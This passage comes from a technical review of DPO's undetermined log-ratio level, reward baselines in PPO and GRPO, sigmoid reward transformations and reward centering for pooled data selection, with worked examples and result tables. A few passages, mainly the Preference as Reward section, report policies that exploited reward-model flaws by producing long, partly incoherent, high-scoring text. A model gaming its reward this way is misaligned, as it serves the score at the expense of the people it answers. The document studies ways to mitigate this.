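Guo, Li and Chen (2025), in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*, call the problem "likelihood underdetermination" and trace it to a regularizer in the DPO loss. They split the loss into two terms. The first raises the log-probability of responses that win more than half of their comparisons and lowers that of responses that lose more than half. The second is the regularizer, which pulls the log-ratios of any two responses together without using preference labels. Ordinary DPO computes both terms on the labeled responses only, which leaves the overall level of the log-ratios undetermined.

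Guo and colleagues prove that computing the regularizer over all responses removes this freedom, provided an optimal policy exists. Every unlabeled response then has the same ratio of trained to reference probability, while preferred responses have a higher ratio and rejected responses a lower one.

### Evidence of drift

In practice the level of the log-ratio usually drifts downward. Pipano and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with DPO on Reddit summaries for four passes over the data, and tracked all 92,900 chosen summaries. Of those that had become less likely after the first pass, 99.6 percent became less likely again in each of the next three. When they trained a much smaller Qwen model on UltraFeedback, a general chat dataset, the figure was 36 percent. The drift varies a great deal with the model and the data.

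*3D-Properties* (2024) describes a similar course, in which chosen responses become more likely early in training and then less likely along with the rejected ones, while probability moves to responses outside the data. It attributes part of the fall to words that the two responses share, since making the rejected response less likely also affects those words in the chosen one. *DPO-Shift* (2025) found that both likelihoods fall on test data too. Nothing in the loss reverses the fall. As Guo and colleagues note, updates shrink toward zero once the gap is large, however low the two probabilities are.

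The chosen responses' probability can fall even when the level is right, because even the optimal policy gives the reference policy's own responses a negative average implicit reward, and chosen responses often resemble those. Measuring the error would require the true soft value, which none of these experiments had. But as the Llama model's probabilities fell, its win rate against its own starting point also fell, from 51.8 percent after one pass to 45.0 after two and 34.7 after four, so it was probably not just approaching the optimum slowly.

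A few tokens can account for much of the fall. Im and colleagues found that in another 8-billion-parameter Llama model after DPO, most token log-ratios were between −2.5 and 2.5, but the lowest in a response was typically around −10. With β at 0.1, one such token lowers the response's implicit reward by 1. This may also be why DPO can improve a model's writing while making the chosen responses less likely.

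### What the remedies restore

Im and colleagues add a penalty that keeps the pair's total probability where it started:

λ · (log((π(y_w|x) + π(y_l|x)) / (π_ref(y_w|x) + π_ref(y_l|x))))²,

where λ sets its strength. In the example the reference total is 0.2. The penalty is 0.48λ for the first policy and 2.59λ for the second, and it is zero for probabilities of 0.15 and 0.05, which have the same gap.

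Guo and colleagues' method, PRO, instead treats all unlabeled responses as a single "hyper-response". Its probability is 1 minus the total probability of the labeled responses, so computing the regularizer takes almost no extra work. The version for pairwise data treats the hyper-response as tied with every labeled response. If a prompt has one pair and both responses have equal weight, this puts the hyper-response's log-ratio midway between those of the two labeled responses.

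The next table keeps the gap at 1.099 and shows the level that each assumption gives.

| Assumption | Probability, chosen | Probability, rejected | Implicit reward, chosen | Implicit reward, rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other responses are as good as the rejected one | 0.250 | 0.083 | 0.92 | −0.18 |
| The pair's total stays at 0.2 | 0.150 | 0.050 | 0.41 | −0.69 |
| Other responses are midway between the two | 0.168 | 0.056 | 0.52 | −0.58 |

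Each assumption gives a definite level, but only the assumption in the first row uses information about the other responses. Keeping the pair's total constant amounts to computing the soft value as if these were the only two responses to the prompt. An excellent pair and a terrible pair can therefore get the same scores, as with the penalty of Eisenstein and colleagues. PRO has the same limitation because it assumes a tie with the unlabeled responses whether the pair is excellent or terrible, so neither method makes levels comparable across prompts.

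In practice, the penalty is also looser than the formula suggests. Probabilities of long responses are tiny and very sensitive to length, so Im and colleagues replace each response's probability with the geometric mean of its token probabilities. If that mean falls from 0.50 to 0.49 in a 200-token response, the penalty hardly changes, but the response becomes about 57 times less likely and, with β at 0.1, its implicit reward drops by 0.4.

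As training methods, both remedies do fairly well. When Im and colleagues trained the Llama model on UltraFeedback, its length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a test of instruction following, was 25.0 percent with the penalty and 21.7 percent with ordinary DPO. Training with the penalty raised the average score on seven knowledge and reasoning benchmarks by 3.0 points over the starting model, while ordinary DPO lowered it by 3.3. The penalized model also picked the better response more often on two of three preference datasets, but such tests compare answers to the same prompt, so they can't detect whether the log-ratio's level is wrong.

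Guo and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on the same dataset. PRO's length-corrected win rate was 20.2 percent, compared with 18.4 percent for DPO, but PRO's uncorrected rate was slightly lower than DPO's. On another dataset, DPO's responses grew much longer during training and its win rate fell, while PRO's stayed about the same.

Pipano and colleagues' method, SquaredPO, changes the score inside the loss from β log t to β(log t)/t, where t is the ratio π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x). When a response becomes ten times less likely than under the reference policy, its log-ratio counts ten times as much. The two policies from the first example now have gaps of 0.37 and 19.0, so their losses differ. But many pairs of probabilities still give the same gap, because the gap provides only one equation for two probabilities.

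SquaredPO therefore limits the log-ratio's drift but does not determine its level. Chosen responses still became less likely on average, but by a smaller amount. Only 4.2 percent of the chosen summaries whose likelihood fell in the first pass kept becoming less likely through the fourth, and the win rate against the starting model was still 51 percent.

Developers of released models use such terms too. The alignment loss in *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025) combines a term for the gap with an optional term that can anchor the probabilities through the absolute implicit rewards.

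### A different condition on the reference policy

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, raise a separate objection to DPO. They argue that it is equivalent to RLHF only if, for every pair,

log π_ref(y_w|x) − log π_ref(y_l|x) > −(r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l))/β.

The reference policy can make the rejected response so much more likely than the chosen one that it remains more likely under the RLHF-optimal policy. Suppose the reference probabilities are 0.05 for the chosen response and 0.5 for the rejected one, β is 1, and the chosen response's reward is higher by 1.099. The optimal policy triples the chosen response's odds against the rejected one, from 1:10 to 3:10, so the rejected response is still more likely.

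Yang and colleagues say that in such cases DPO optimizes for a relative advantage over the reference policy, while RLHF optimizes for "absolute alignment". To fix this, they add constraints to the RLHF objective to favor policies that are more likely to write the chosen response than the rejected one.

The implicit reward still measures the gap despite this. The two log-ratios in the example still differ by 1.099, and the identity behind that difference holds whichever response the policy prefers. This also doesn't help with the level, because "absolute" here means that the chosen response is more likely than the rejected one, and multiplying both probabilities by M changes neither that ordering nor the condition on the reference policy.

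### Scoring without the reference model

All of these scores require the reference policy's probabilities, but developers often release a DPO model without saying which model they started from, or without releasing it. Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), in *RewardBench*, compare DPO models by their log-ratios when the reference model is available. Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *RM-Bench*, set π_ref to 1 when it isn't. The score then becomes

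β log π(y|x) = implicit reward + β log π_ref(y|x).

The last term measures how likely the response was before training, and it depends heavily on length. Suppose every token has a reference probability of 0.5 and β is 0.1. The term is then −2.8 for a 40-token answer and −27.7 for a 400-token one. Even if the longer answer's real reward were higher by 2, it would still rank below the shorter one.

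Liu and colleagues tested the effect on DPO models trained from one reference model on four preference datasets, and on ordinary reward models trained on the same data. The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which each model picked the better response. Random guessing would score 50%.

| Training data | DPO with reference | Ordinary reward model | DPO without reference |
|---|---|---|---|
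| HH-RLHF | 62.1 | 60.1 | 54.4 |
| StackExchange | 59.9 | 56.9 | 53.6 |
| Nectar | 58.8 | 54.1 | 44.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 57.5 | 52.2 | 47.8 |

Leaving out the reference lowered performance by 6 to 14 points and made the best method the worst. RM-Bench is especially hard for a score without the reference, because it compares every style of the better answer with every style of the worse one. In chat, the concise answers average 40 tokens and the detailed ones 350 to 490, so the length term could easily decide many of the comparisons.

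Dividing by length removes only part of the problem. *SimPO* (2024) trains without a reference policy and uses β times the average log-probability per token as the reward. Responses of different lengths then score the same if their tokens are equally predictable on average. But routine code with a typical token probability of 0.9 would score −0.11β, while an original poem with a typical token probability of 0.4 would score −0.92β, even if the poem were the better piece of work.

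Without a reference, the zero is the same on every prompt, but it stands for a response that the model is certain to write.

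## When does the choice of reference change what a policy learns?

Subtracting a reference response's reward or the soft value V(x) shifts all rewards for a prompt equally. This leaves the optimal policy in RLHF unchanged, though it can affect how smoothly training goes. The choice of reference does change the optimal policy if a developer applies a nonlinear function after the subtraction, or picks the policy with the best worst-case reward.

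### The average update stays the same

Policy gradient methods such as PPO sample a response y from the policy and then change the network's parameters in proportion to

(r(x,y) − b(x)) · ∇ log π(y|x).

The gradient ∇ log π(y|x) is the direction of change that makes y more likely. The baseline b(x) can be any number that doesn't depend on y, such as zero, a reference response's reward or V(x). Averaged over the policy's own responses, the baseline contributes

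b(x) · Σ_y π(y|x) ∇ log π(y|x) = b(x) · ∇ Σ_y π(y|x) = 0,

because the probabilities always sum to 1.

In the earlier two-response example (reference probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, rewards 0 and 2), suppose the policy has a single parameter, the log-odds of the better response. At the start of training, the gradient is 0.8 for the better response and −0.2 for the worse one. Without the KL penalty, which is zero at this point, the possible updates are:

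| Baseline | Update after the worse response | Update after the better response | Average update | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, with an offset of 10 on both rewards | −2 | 9.6 | 0.32 | 4.64 |
| Worse response's reward (0) | 0 | 1.6 | 0.32 | 0.64 |
| Mean reward (0.4) | 0.08 | 1.28 | 0.32 | 0.48 |
| Soft value (0.82) | 0.16 | 0.94 | 0.32 | 0.31 |
| Better response's reward (2) | 0.4 | 0 | 0.32 | 0.16 |

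The average update is the same in every row, but the offset makes single updates about seven times as noisy. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) and *Shrinking the Variance* (2025) both give the general rule that a baseline affects the variance of the updates but not their expected value.

### How a constant can still affect training

PPO learns its baseline with a second network, the critic, which predicts the reward. If rewards contain arbitrary offsets, the critic has to learn them too. PPO also uses the critic's predictions to divide credit among tokens, so the critic's errors can bias the updates as well as make them noisier. Wu, Zhu and colleagues point out in *Pairwise Proximal Policy Optimization* (2023) that PPO can therefore give different results with two reward models that imply the same preferences. Subtracting a reference reward removes the offsets, so the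 critic doesn't have to learn them.

Wu and colleagues' own method needs no critic. It samples two responses to the same prompt and bases the update on the difference between their rewards, so each response in effect serves as the other's reference. Wu and colleagues derive this update from the ordinary policy gradient, using the policy's mean reward as the baseline.

As *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains, GRPO replaces PPO's learned baseline with one computed from a group of responses. It subtracts the group's mean reward and, in its original form, divides by the standard deviation. Subtracting a reference reward from every response's reward beforehand has no effect, since the group mean falls by the same amount.

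The same step can remove the partition function, Z(x). *DeepVideo-R1* (Park, Na and colleagues, 2025) standardizes both the rewards and the policy's log-ratios within each group, then trains the policy so that the standardized log-ratios match the standardized rewards. Z(x) is the same for every response in the group, so it cancels along with the offset. The log-ratios compare the policy with its own previous version.

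### Contrastive rewards

In 2024, Shen and colleagues reported large gains from training a 7-billion-parameter Llama model with PPO on "contrastive rewards". They computed these by taking each response's reward and subtracting the mean reward of up to five responses sampled from the starting model for the same prompt.

They compared its responses with those of ordinary PPO and DPO. One set of verdicts came from GPT-4. In the other, three annotators voted whenever GPT-4's verdict was a tie or changed when the responses were swapped. The table gives the win percentage minus the loss percentage.

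| Task | Against PPO, with annotators | Against PPO, GPT-4 only | Against DPO, with annotators | Against DPO, GPT-4 only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 17.7 | 11.0 | 11.8 | 6.9 |
| Helpfulness | 18.5 | 9.8 | 58.8 | 26.5 |
| Reddit summaries | 28.0 | 27.0 | 23.0 | 18.0 |
| Safety dialogues | 6.1 | 7.1 | 2.3 | 6.7 |

For helpfulness against PPO, the paper gives 18.5 in one place and 23.0 in another. The 23.0 is probably a copying error, because its wins, ties and losses are identical to those for summaries against DPO. The first three tasks had only about 100 prompts each, so the leads over PPO in the annotators' judgments have standard errors of roughly 7 to 9 points. Results also differed between two reward models used as additional judges. On the combined helpfulness and harmlessness data, one scored the new model's response above PPO's 54 percent of the time, and the other did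 so 77 percent of the time.

Shen and colleagues argue that contrastive rewards reduce the influence on training of prompts where the reward model is unreliable. In their analysis, every reward is 0 or 1. The reward model wrongly gives a bad response a 1 with probability c₀ and a good response a 0 with probability c₁. The average contrastive reward then contains the factor 1 − c₀ − c₁, which shrinks as errors become more common.

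But this factor comes from the errors and is present without any subtraction. If a fraction p of a policy's responses are good, its average raw reward is

c₀ + (1 − c₀ − c₁) · p.

With both error rates at 0.3, raising p from 0.5 to 0.7 raises the average reward from 0.50 to 0.58, a gain of 0.08 compared with 0.2 for an accurate reward model. Subtracting a reference average of 0.50 changes the two averages to 0 and 0.08 but leaves the gain the same. Ordinary PPO has the same penalty on uncertainty.

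The theorem behind the claim also gives a wrong answer in a simple case. Suppose the reward model makes no errors, and the policy is identical to the starting model and writes good responses 80 percent of the time. The average contrastive reward is zero because the two models have the same average reward, but the theorem's formula gives 0.19. The proof assumes that the two rewards match equally often whether the policy's response is good or bad, but here they match 80 percent of the time when it is good and 20 percent when it is bad.

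The gains over PPO could still be real, because subtraction reduces noise and makes the critic's job easier. But Shen and colleagues also changed the scale of the rewards. They multiplied the contrastive reward by

λ = (running mean of the raw rewards) / (running mean of the contrastive rewards).

If the raw rewards average 3 and the contrastive rewards average 0.5, λ is 3/0.5 = 6. This makes the gaps between responses six times as large, which has the same effect as dividing β by 6 unless the KL penalty grows as well. Adding 10 to every raw reward would raise λ to 26, so the arbitrary level that the subtraction removed affects training again. At the start of training, when the policy still matches the starting model, the average contrastive reward is close to zero, so λ could be very large or negative. The comparison with PPO therefore doesn't isolate the effect of subtracting a reference.

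It is also hard to explain why more reference samples help by their accuracy alone. Shen and colleagues drew the samples before training, so the noise in each prompt's mean was another constant, which couldn't change the optimal policy. Going from one sample to five raised the lead over PPO on helpfulness by 15.6 points. That gain may be partly chance, since its standard error is about 12 points if the two comparisons were independent.

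### A curve after the subtraction

The log-sigmoid transformation that Wang and colleagues proposed in 2024 does change the optimal policy. They call a response good if a rater would prefer it to the reference response y0, which under the Bradley–Terry model has probability σ(r(x,y) − r(x,y0)). They want the trained policy to write what the starting model would write, given that the response is good. By Bayes' rule, the probability of such a response is proportional to π_ref(y|x) · P(good|x,y). Adding an exponent to control the strength of the change gives the target

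π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · P(good|x,y)^(1/β).

RLHF with a reward u leads to a policy proportional to π_ref(y|x) · exp(u(x,y)/β). The two policies match if

u(x,y) = log P(good|x,y) = log σ(r(x,y) − r(x,y0)).

The two responses discussed earlier beat the reference 99 and 99.9 percent of the time. With β = 1, training on raw rewards multiplies the odds of the second against the first by about 10, while training on the transformed rewards multiplies them by only 1.01.

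The slope of log σ is the probability of losing to the reference. A small increase in reward therefore counts half as much as it would without the transformation for a response that wins half the time, and a hundredth as much for one that wins 99 percent of the time. Changing the reference moves each response along the curve. The next table shows how the gap between rewards of 0 and 2 depends on the reference's reward. The last column shows the gap using σ without the logarithm, as Fu and colleagues do.

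| Reference's reward | Gap after plain subtraction | Gap after log σ | Gap after σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 2 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 0 | 2 | 0.57 | 0.38 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.43 | 0.38 |
| 6 | 2 | 1.98 | 0.02 |

With the usual reference probabilities and β = 1, plain subtraction leads to a policy that writes the better response 65 percent of the time, whatever the reference reward. With log σ, the policy writes it 21 percent of the time when the reference reward is −3 and 51 percent of the time when it is 2.

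The reference can also change which of two policies gets the higher average. Suppose one policy always earns a reward of 1, while another earns 0 or 3 with equal probability. Subtracting any reference reward leaves the second policy with the higher average. If log σ is then applied to the difference, the first policy has the higher average when the reference reward is 0 (−0.31 versus −0.37), but the second does when the reference reward is 3 (−1.87 versus −2.13).

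Wang and colleagues use a canned refusal as the reference for harmlessness and the 85th percentile for helpfulness. Improvement above these references adds little to the reward.

The transformation also changes how several rewards combine. Suppose one response beats its references 90 percent of the time on both helpfulness and harmlessness, and another beats them 45 percent of the time on helpfulness and 99 percent on harmlessness. The sums of their centered rewards are equal, because the second response's very high score on harmlessness makes up for its low score on helpfulness. Adding the transformed rewards amounts to multiplying the probabilities, which gives the chance that a response beats both references if the two judgments are independent. That chance is 81 percent for the first response and about 45 percent for the second.

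In Wang and colleagues' experiments with a small PaLM 2 model, policies trained on transformed rewards had higher win rates than policies trained on raw rewards when both had moved equally far from the starting model. Policies trained on the sum of raw rewards got worse when they moved far from the starting model, a sign that they were exploiting flaws in the reward models.

### Preference as Reward

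Fu and colleagues train on σ(r(x,y) − r(x,y0)), the predicted probability of beating the reference, and call the method Preference as Reward (PAR). The latest version of their paper, from 2026, compares PAR with other reward transformations, using PPO and a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. The table gives each method's length-corrected win rate against the starting model on AlpacaEval 2 after one pass through the training data.

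| Reward used in PPO | Reference for each prompt | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Raw reward | No | 0.1% |
| Standardized with a running mean and standard deviation | No | 0.03% |
| log σ, with the 85th percentile as reference | Yes | 47.6% |
| Rescaled with a running minimum and maximum | No | 67.0% |
| PAR | Yes | 70.8% |

The 0.1 percent reflects a collapse in training. The policy learned to write long answers full of phrases that the reward model scored highly, some of them incoherent. An earlier checkpoint would have done better, and Fu and colleagues acknowledge that PAR has only a limited effect on the best checkpoint's win rate. PAR's main benefit is that developers don't have to stop training at exactly the right moment.

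Rescaling rewards with a running minimum and maximum uses no reference response, yet it did almost as well as PAR, so keeping rewards within a narrow range may explain most of the improvement in this test. PAR's advantage was clearer in a second pass through the data, when its win rate held steady and the win rate with rescaling fell.

The reference does matter once a developer has chosen a sigmoid. Fu and colleagues found that σ(r(x,y)), with no reference, did substantially worse than PAR with a single reference response. The policy starts as the model that wrote the references, so its centered rewards begin near zero, where σ has its maximum slope of 0.25. Without centering, a prompt whose rewards are around 5 starts where the slope is only 0.007. Centered versions of tanh, another S-shaped function, also beat uncentered ones.

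One reference response worked about as well as ten, and noise in a single reference only shifts a prompt's responses somewhat along the curve.

Fu and colleagues attribute much of PAR's benefit to a more stable critic. They prove that with bounded rewards, the variance of the total rewards the critic has to predict is at most 1/(1 − γ)², where γ is the discount factor. With their setting of γ = 0.999, this bound is a million, which is too loose to explain much. Their comparison between algorithms is better evidence. With A2C, which also trains a critic, the small Gemma model's win rate collapsed to 0.40 on raw rewards but stayed near 0.74 with PAR. With GRPO, which has no critic, the win rate was stable with either reward.

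PAR had mixed effects under GRPO on other models. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model's win rate fell from about 0.68 to 0.52 with raw rewards and ended near 0.62 with PAR, while DPO reached 0.74. On a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, the final win rate was slightly higher with raw rewards (0.84) than with PAR (0.81).

GRPO standardizes rewards within each group, which cancels any shift or change of scale applied to the whole group. The reference reward therefore matters only through the curvature of σ, because it determines which part of the curve the rewards fall on. For example, in a group with rewards of 0, 1 and 5, the middle response's standardized score is −0.46 on raw rewards, −0.05 after σ with a reference reward of 0, and −0.68 after σ with a reference reward of 5.

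### Responses from another policy

Subtracting a baseline leaves the average gradient unchanged only if the responses are sampled from the policy being trained. Developers often reuse older responses or train on another model's, and the average of ∇ log π(y|x) over those responses is generally not zero. That average is the direction in which supervised fine-tuning on the responses would move the policy, so lowering the baseline pushes the policy toward imitating them.

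Cao, Yuan and Xie (2026) prove in *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* that, for a broad class of such updates, training can settle at the optimal policy only if one of two conditions holds. The first is that developers weight each response by its probability under the trained policy divided by its probability under the policy that generated it, but these weights become extremely noisy for long responses. The second is that the reward includes the KL penalty and the baseline equals V(x) at the optimum.

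The second way works because, at the optimal policy π∗, the penalized reward r(x,y) − β log(π∗(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) equals V(x) for every response. Subtracting V(x) therefore leaves zero, no matter which policy wrote the response. A reference response's reward generally differs from V(x), so using it as the baseline would change the policy that training converges to. Cao and colleagues use the mean of the penalized rewards in a group, which equals V(x) at the optimum and requires no separate estimate.

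In the two-response example, suppose all the data come from the reference policy, which writes the better response 20 percent of the time. If the baseline is the group mean, the trained policy writes it 65 percent of the time, which is optimal. Lowering the baseline by 1 reduces this to about 38 percent, which is closer to the data. Cao and colleagues show that lowering the baseline this way is a form of pessimism, a standard precaution when learning from a fixed dataset.

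### Choosing a policy by its worst plausible reward

Pessimism guards against a reward model that is wrong about responses unlike those in its training data. Many reward functions may fit the comparisons almost equally well, so the developer judges each policy by its worst result among them. Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, choose the policy π that maximizes

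min over plausible r of (average of r under π − average of r under μ_ref),

where μ_ref is a reference distribution over responses. They recommend the distribution that produced one of the two responses in each recorded comparison.

For any single reward function, the second average is the same for all policies and can't affect the choice. But different policies can have different worst-case reward functions, so the minimum may subtract a different amount from each. Suppose two reward functions fit the data equally well:

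| Response | First reward function | Second reward function |
|---|---|---|
| a | 2 | 0 |
| b | 1 | 1 |
| c | 0 | 0 |

If c is the reference, the worst-case advantage is 0 for a and 1 for b, so b is the best choice. If a is the reference, the worst-case advantage is 0 for a and −1 for b, so a is the best choice.

Without a reference, the choice between a and b would be arbitrary. Their worst-case rewards are 0 and 1, which favors b. Adding 10 to the second reward function fits the comparisons just as well, but changes the worst-case rewards to 2 and 1, which favors a. Zhan and colleagues include a reference because comparisons can show how uncertain the difference between two rewards is, but not how uncertain a single reward is.

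Using the reference also guarantees that the chosen policy is at least as good as the reference, provided the true reward function is among the plausible ones. This is because the reference's advantage is zero under every reward function, so the chosen policy's worst-case advantage is at least zero. Zhan and colleagues also bound how far the chosen policy can fall short of any other policy. The bound shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons and is tighter when the data cover the differences between that other policy and the reference well. Finding the minimum exactly is computationally hard in general, so they suggest an approximation in practice.

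Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, add the usual KL penalty and assume that the reward is a linear function of a list of numerical features φ(x,y). They subtract from a policy's estimated reward an uncertainty penalty proportional to

‖average of φ under π − ν‖,

where ν is usually the average of the features under a reference policy, often the starting model. The double bars stand for a distance that counts more in directions where the comparisons contain little information. Changing ν changes this distance by different amounts for different policies, so it can change which policy wins. The penalty is zero for the reference policy, which guarantees that the chosen policy scores at least as well on the KL-penalized objective, however limited the data are.

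Xiong and colleagues also describe a version that penalizes each response separately, which developers can use directly in PPO. It lacks this guarantee because single responses from the reference policy differ from their average, so it penalizes them too.

A developer can subtract one policy's reward and use a different policy in the KL penalty. *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (2024) has separate inputs for the baseline policy in the rewards and the reference policy in the log-ratios. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) drops the KL penalty. It trains a reward model to give the policy a low score relative to a reference policy, and trains the policy to raise that score. Without subtracting the reference policy's score, the reward model could lower the policy's score by lowering every reward for a prompt equally, which wouldn't affect its fit to the comparisons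 or give the policy anything to learn from.

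## What happens when responses to different prompts are ranked together?

A developer who wants to fine-tune a model on good examples often has more responses than the training budget allows. Pooled selection is one way to choose among them. The developer scores all responses to all prompts, ranks them in one list and keeps the top fraction. This can keep four responses to one prompt and none to another.

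Keeping the best response to each prompt would avoid comparing rewards across prompts, but it would keep the least bad of four poor answers and discard the second best of four excellent ones. Ranking all the responses together can do better only if the rewards show which prompts have the good answers. The Bradley–Terry loss doesn't ensure this, because adding a constant to all the rewards for one prompt leaves the loss unchanged.

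Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested subtracting the rewards of reference responses before pooling and found that it usually makes the selection worse, even though it removes the arbitrary offsets.

### Raw and centered rewards on the same pool

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski used 378 prompts from HelpSteer, a dataset of responses that people rated for helpfulness from 0 to 4. Each prompt had four responses, and one annotator rated each response. Six reward models scored all 1,512 responses. For each reward model, they kept the 454 responses with the highest rewards (30 percent) and averaged their human ratings. They then repeated the selection after subtracting from each reward the average reward of twelve reference responses to the same prompt, six from each of two small language models.

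| Reward model | Training data | Average rating, raw selection | Share of selection replaced by centering | Change in average rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3 | Comparisons | 3.27 | 50% | −0.33 |
| Skywork-Llama-3.1 | Comparisons | 3.24 | 50% | −0.26 |
| Tulu-3 | Comparisons | 3.20 | 38% | −0.15 |
| ArmoRM | Ratings | 3.33 | 28% | −0.13 |
| URM | Ratings | 3.28 | 31% | −0.15 |
| DPA | Ratings | 3.31 | 23% | −0.07 |

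Random selection would average 2.83, and selecting by the human ratings would average 3.73. With the first model, selecting by raw rewards beat random selection by 0.44 points, and selecting by centered rewards beat it by only 0.11. Yet centering never changed the order of the four responses to a prompt.

The change in the average rating equals the share of responses replaced times the difference in average rating between the new responses and the ones they replaced. For the first model, the new responses averaged 2.65 and the replaced ones 3.31, which gives 0.50 · (2.65 − 3.31) = −0.33. With centering, 29 to 102 fewer of the 454 selected responses came from the third of prompts with the best-rated answers, and 28 to 91 more came from the third with the worst-rated answers, depending on the reward model.

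Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also calculated how much each raw selection could gain if someone who knew the ratings chose how many responses to keep from each prompt but had to follow the reward model's order within each prompt. The gain was 0.36 to 0.48 points, and correcting the order within prompts added only about 0.04 to 0.06 more. Some of the first gain can't be achieved because a single annotator's rating is partly noise, but the selections clearly lost much more from drawing on the wrong prompts than from misordered responses within a prompt.

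Centering lowered the average rating at every share from 10 to 70 percent. It also worsened selections based on direct ratings from two commercial language models, by 0.10 points for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and 0.22 points for Claude Haiku 5.5.

Two other datasets gave similar results. In RoSE, eight systems summarized 500 news articles, and each summary is scored from 0 to 1 by how much of the important content it includes. Centering lowered the average score of the selected summaries by up to 0.05 for five of the six reward models, though one of these drops was within sampling error. The average was practically unchanged for the sixth, ArmoRM. IFEval has 541 prompts with instructions that a program can check. Centering lowered the share of selected responses that followed all their instructions by 6 to 11 percentage points. On half of these prompts, all six candidate responses passed or all six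 failed, so a selection could improve there only by choosing the right prompts.

The size of the loss depended on which model wrote the references. Using only the six references from Qwen3-1.7B made the selections 0.03 to 0.09 points worse than using all twelve. Six references from a third model, Phi-3.5-mini, gave the smallest losses, 0.02 to 0.26 points. None of these sets made centered rewards better than raw ones. Subtracting only part of the references' average didn't help either. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski chose the fraction to subtract on one half of the prompts for use on the other half, the best fraction was zero in all but one case, where it was 0.1.

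Better data selection should produce a better fine-tuned model, but their preliminary test found no difference. They trained two copies of a 1.7-billion-parameter model with DPO, one on the data kept by raw rewards and the other on the data kept by centered rewards. The two training sets shared a little under half of their contents. Two language models acting as judges preferred neither copy. The test was too weak to settle the matter, because both copies won only 50 to 51 percent of comparisons with the model they started from. The judges were also unreliable. When the order of the responses was swapped, they gave the same verdict on at most 27 percent of prompts.

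### How a free level can carry information

Three of the six reward models learned from comparisons, but their absolute scores were still useful because each model uses the same parameters to score all prompts.

Suppose a reward is a weighted sum of features, and one feature is whether the response answers the question. On many training prompts, one response answers it and the other doesn't, and the network learns a weight of, say, 2 for this feature from those comparisons. The weight then applies to every prompt. If all four responses to one prompt answer the question and all four responses to another don't, this feature makes the first four rewards higher by 2, even though nobody compared the two groups.

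A prompt's features, such as its topic or length, are the same for every response to it. They cancel when those responses are compared, so training leaves their weights arbitrary. The absolute level of a trained reward model's scores therefore reflects both response quality and accidents of training.

Subtracting a reference's reward removes both. References answer the same prompts as the candidates, so they tend to be good on easy prompts and weak on hard ones. Suppose a good answer to an easy prompt and its reference both have a reward of 3. The answer's centered reward is then 0. If a poor answer to a hard prompt has a reward of 1.5 and its reference has a reward of 1, its centered reward is 0.5, so it ranks above the good answer.

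Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found evidence of both parts. Across the HelpSteer prompts, the average reward of a prompt's responses had a correlation of 0.40 to 0.58 with their average human rating. When the rewards came from one half of a prompt's responses and the ratings from the other half, the correlation was still 0.22 to 0.31, compared with only 0.38 between the human ratings of the two halves. But when a fixed instruction such as "Please respond." replaced every prompt, the correlation between average rewards and average ratings fell to between −0.03 and 0.15. The useful part of the level therefore seems to depend on how well the responses fit the prompt, not just on how polished they are.

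The arbitrary part is visible in HelpSteer2, a later dataset. The average human rating there hardly differs between prompts, but differences between prompts still made up 34 to 64 percent of the variation in the six models' rewards.

On HelpSteer, the level helped considerably in selecting responses, even without any ranking within prompts. A predictor that gave all four responses to a prompt the same score selected responses with an average rating of 3.02 to 3.15. For both Skywork models, this was higher than the average rating of responses selected by centered rewards.

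### Training the level on purpose

Ratings can teach a network the level directly. For a group of n responses to one prompt, let e_j be the reward of response j minus its rating, and let ē be the average of these errors. The average squared error then splits into two parts:

(1/n) Σ_j e_j² = (1/n) Σ_j (e_j − ē)² + (average reward − average rating)².

The first part measures errors in the gaps between responses, and the second measures the error in the level. If four responses have ratings of 4, 3, 3 and 2 and rewards of 2, 1, 1 and 0, the first part is zero and the second is 4.

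Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained three versions of the same reward model on 5,239 HelpSteer prompts. One used the full loss, one used average ratings shuffled between prompts, and one omitted the second part of the loss. They trained each version five times at two sizes and tested it on 1,123 other prompts. The table gives the average rating of the top 30 percent of responses and the share of same-prompt response pairs that the model ordered correctly.

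| Average ratings used in training | Selected rating, 1.7B model | Correct pairs, 1.7B model | Selected rating, 0.6B model | Correct pairs, 0.6B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3.35 | 75.3% | 3.30 | 73.4% |
| Shuffled | 3.23 | 74.7% | 3.18 | 73.7% |
| Omitted | 3.23 | 76.1% | 3.20 | 74.2% |

The correct averages gave a better selection than either alternative in all five runs at both sizes. The version without them was the best at ordering responses to the same prompt, which is what the usual benchmarks measure. A developer who relied on those benchmarks would therefore have chosen the wrong model for ranking responses to different prompts together.

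A second experiment, with training pairs from HelpSteer2, compared ratings with ordinary Bradley–Terry training. For the 1.7-billion-parameter model, ratings improved the pooled selection on HelpSteer by 0.18 points, but improved the best response out of four by only about 0.02, which could be chance.

The same experiment gives the clearest evidence that levels can come from generalization alone. The version trained without average ratings had no information about levels in its loss. Centering its rewards still lowered the average rating of its selection by 0.16 points, so its levels must have contained something useful.

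### When centering is the right choice

Centering is right when the developer wants the largest improvement over the reference, as the company in the earlier example did when it could replace only one of its answers. It is also right when a developer is looking for examples that improve on what a model already writes.

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski checked this by centering the human ratings too. They subtracted the average for the other responses to the same prompt from each reward, each rating, or both. The table gives the range of correlations across seven reward models on HelpSteer.

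| | Human rating | Human rating, centered |
|---|---|---|
| Raw reward | 0.39 to 0.54 | 0.22 to 0.31 |
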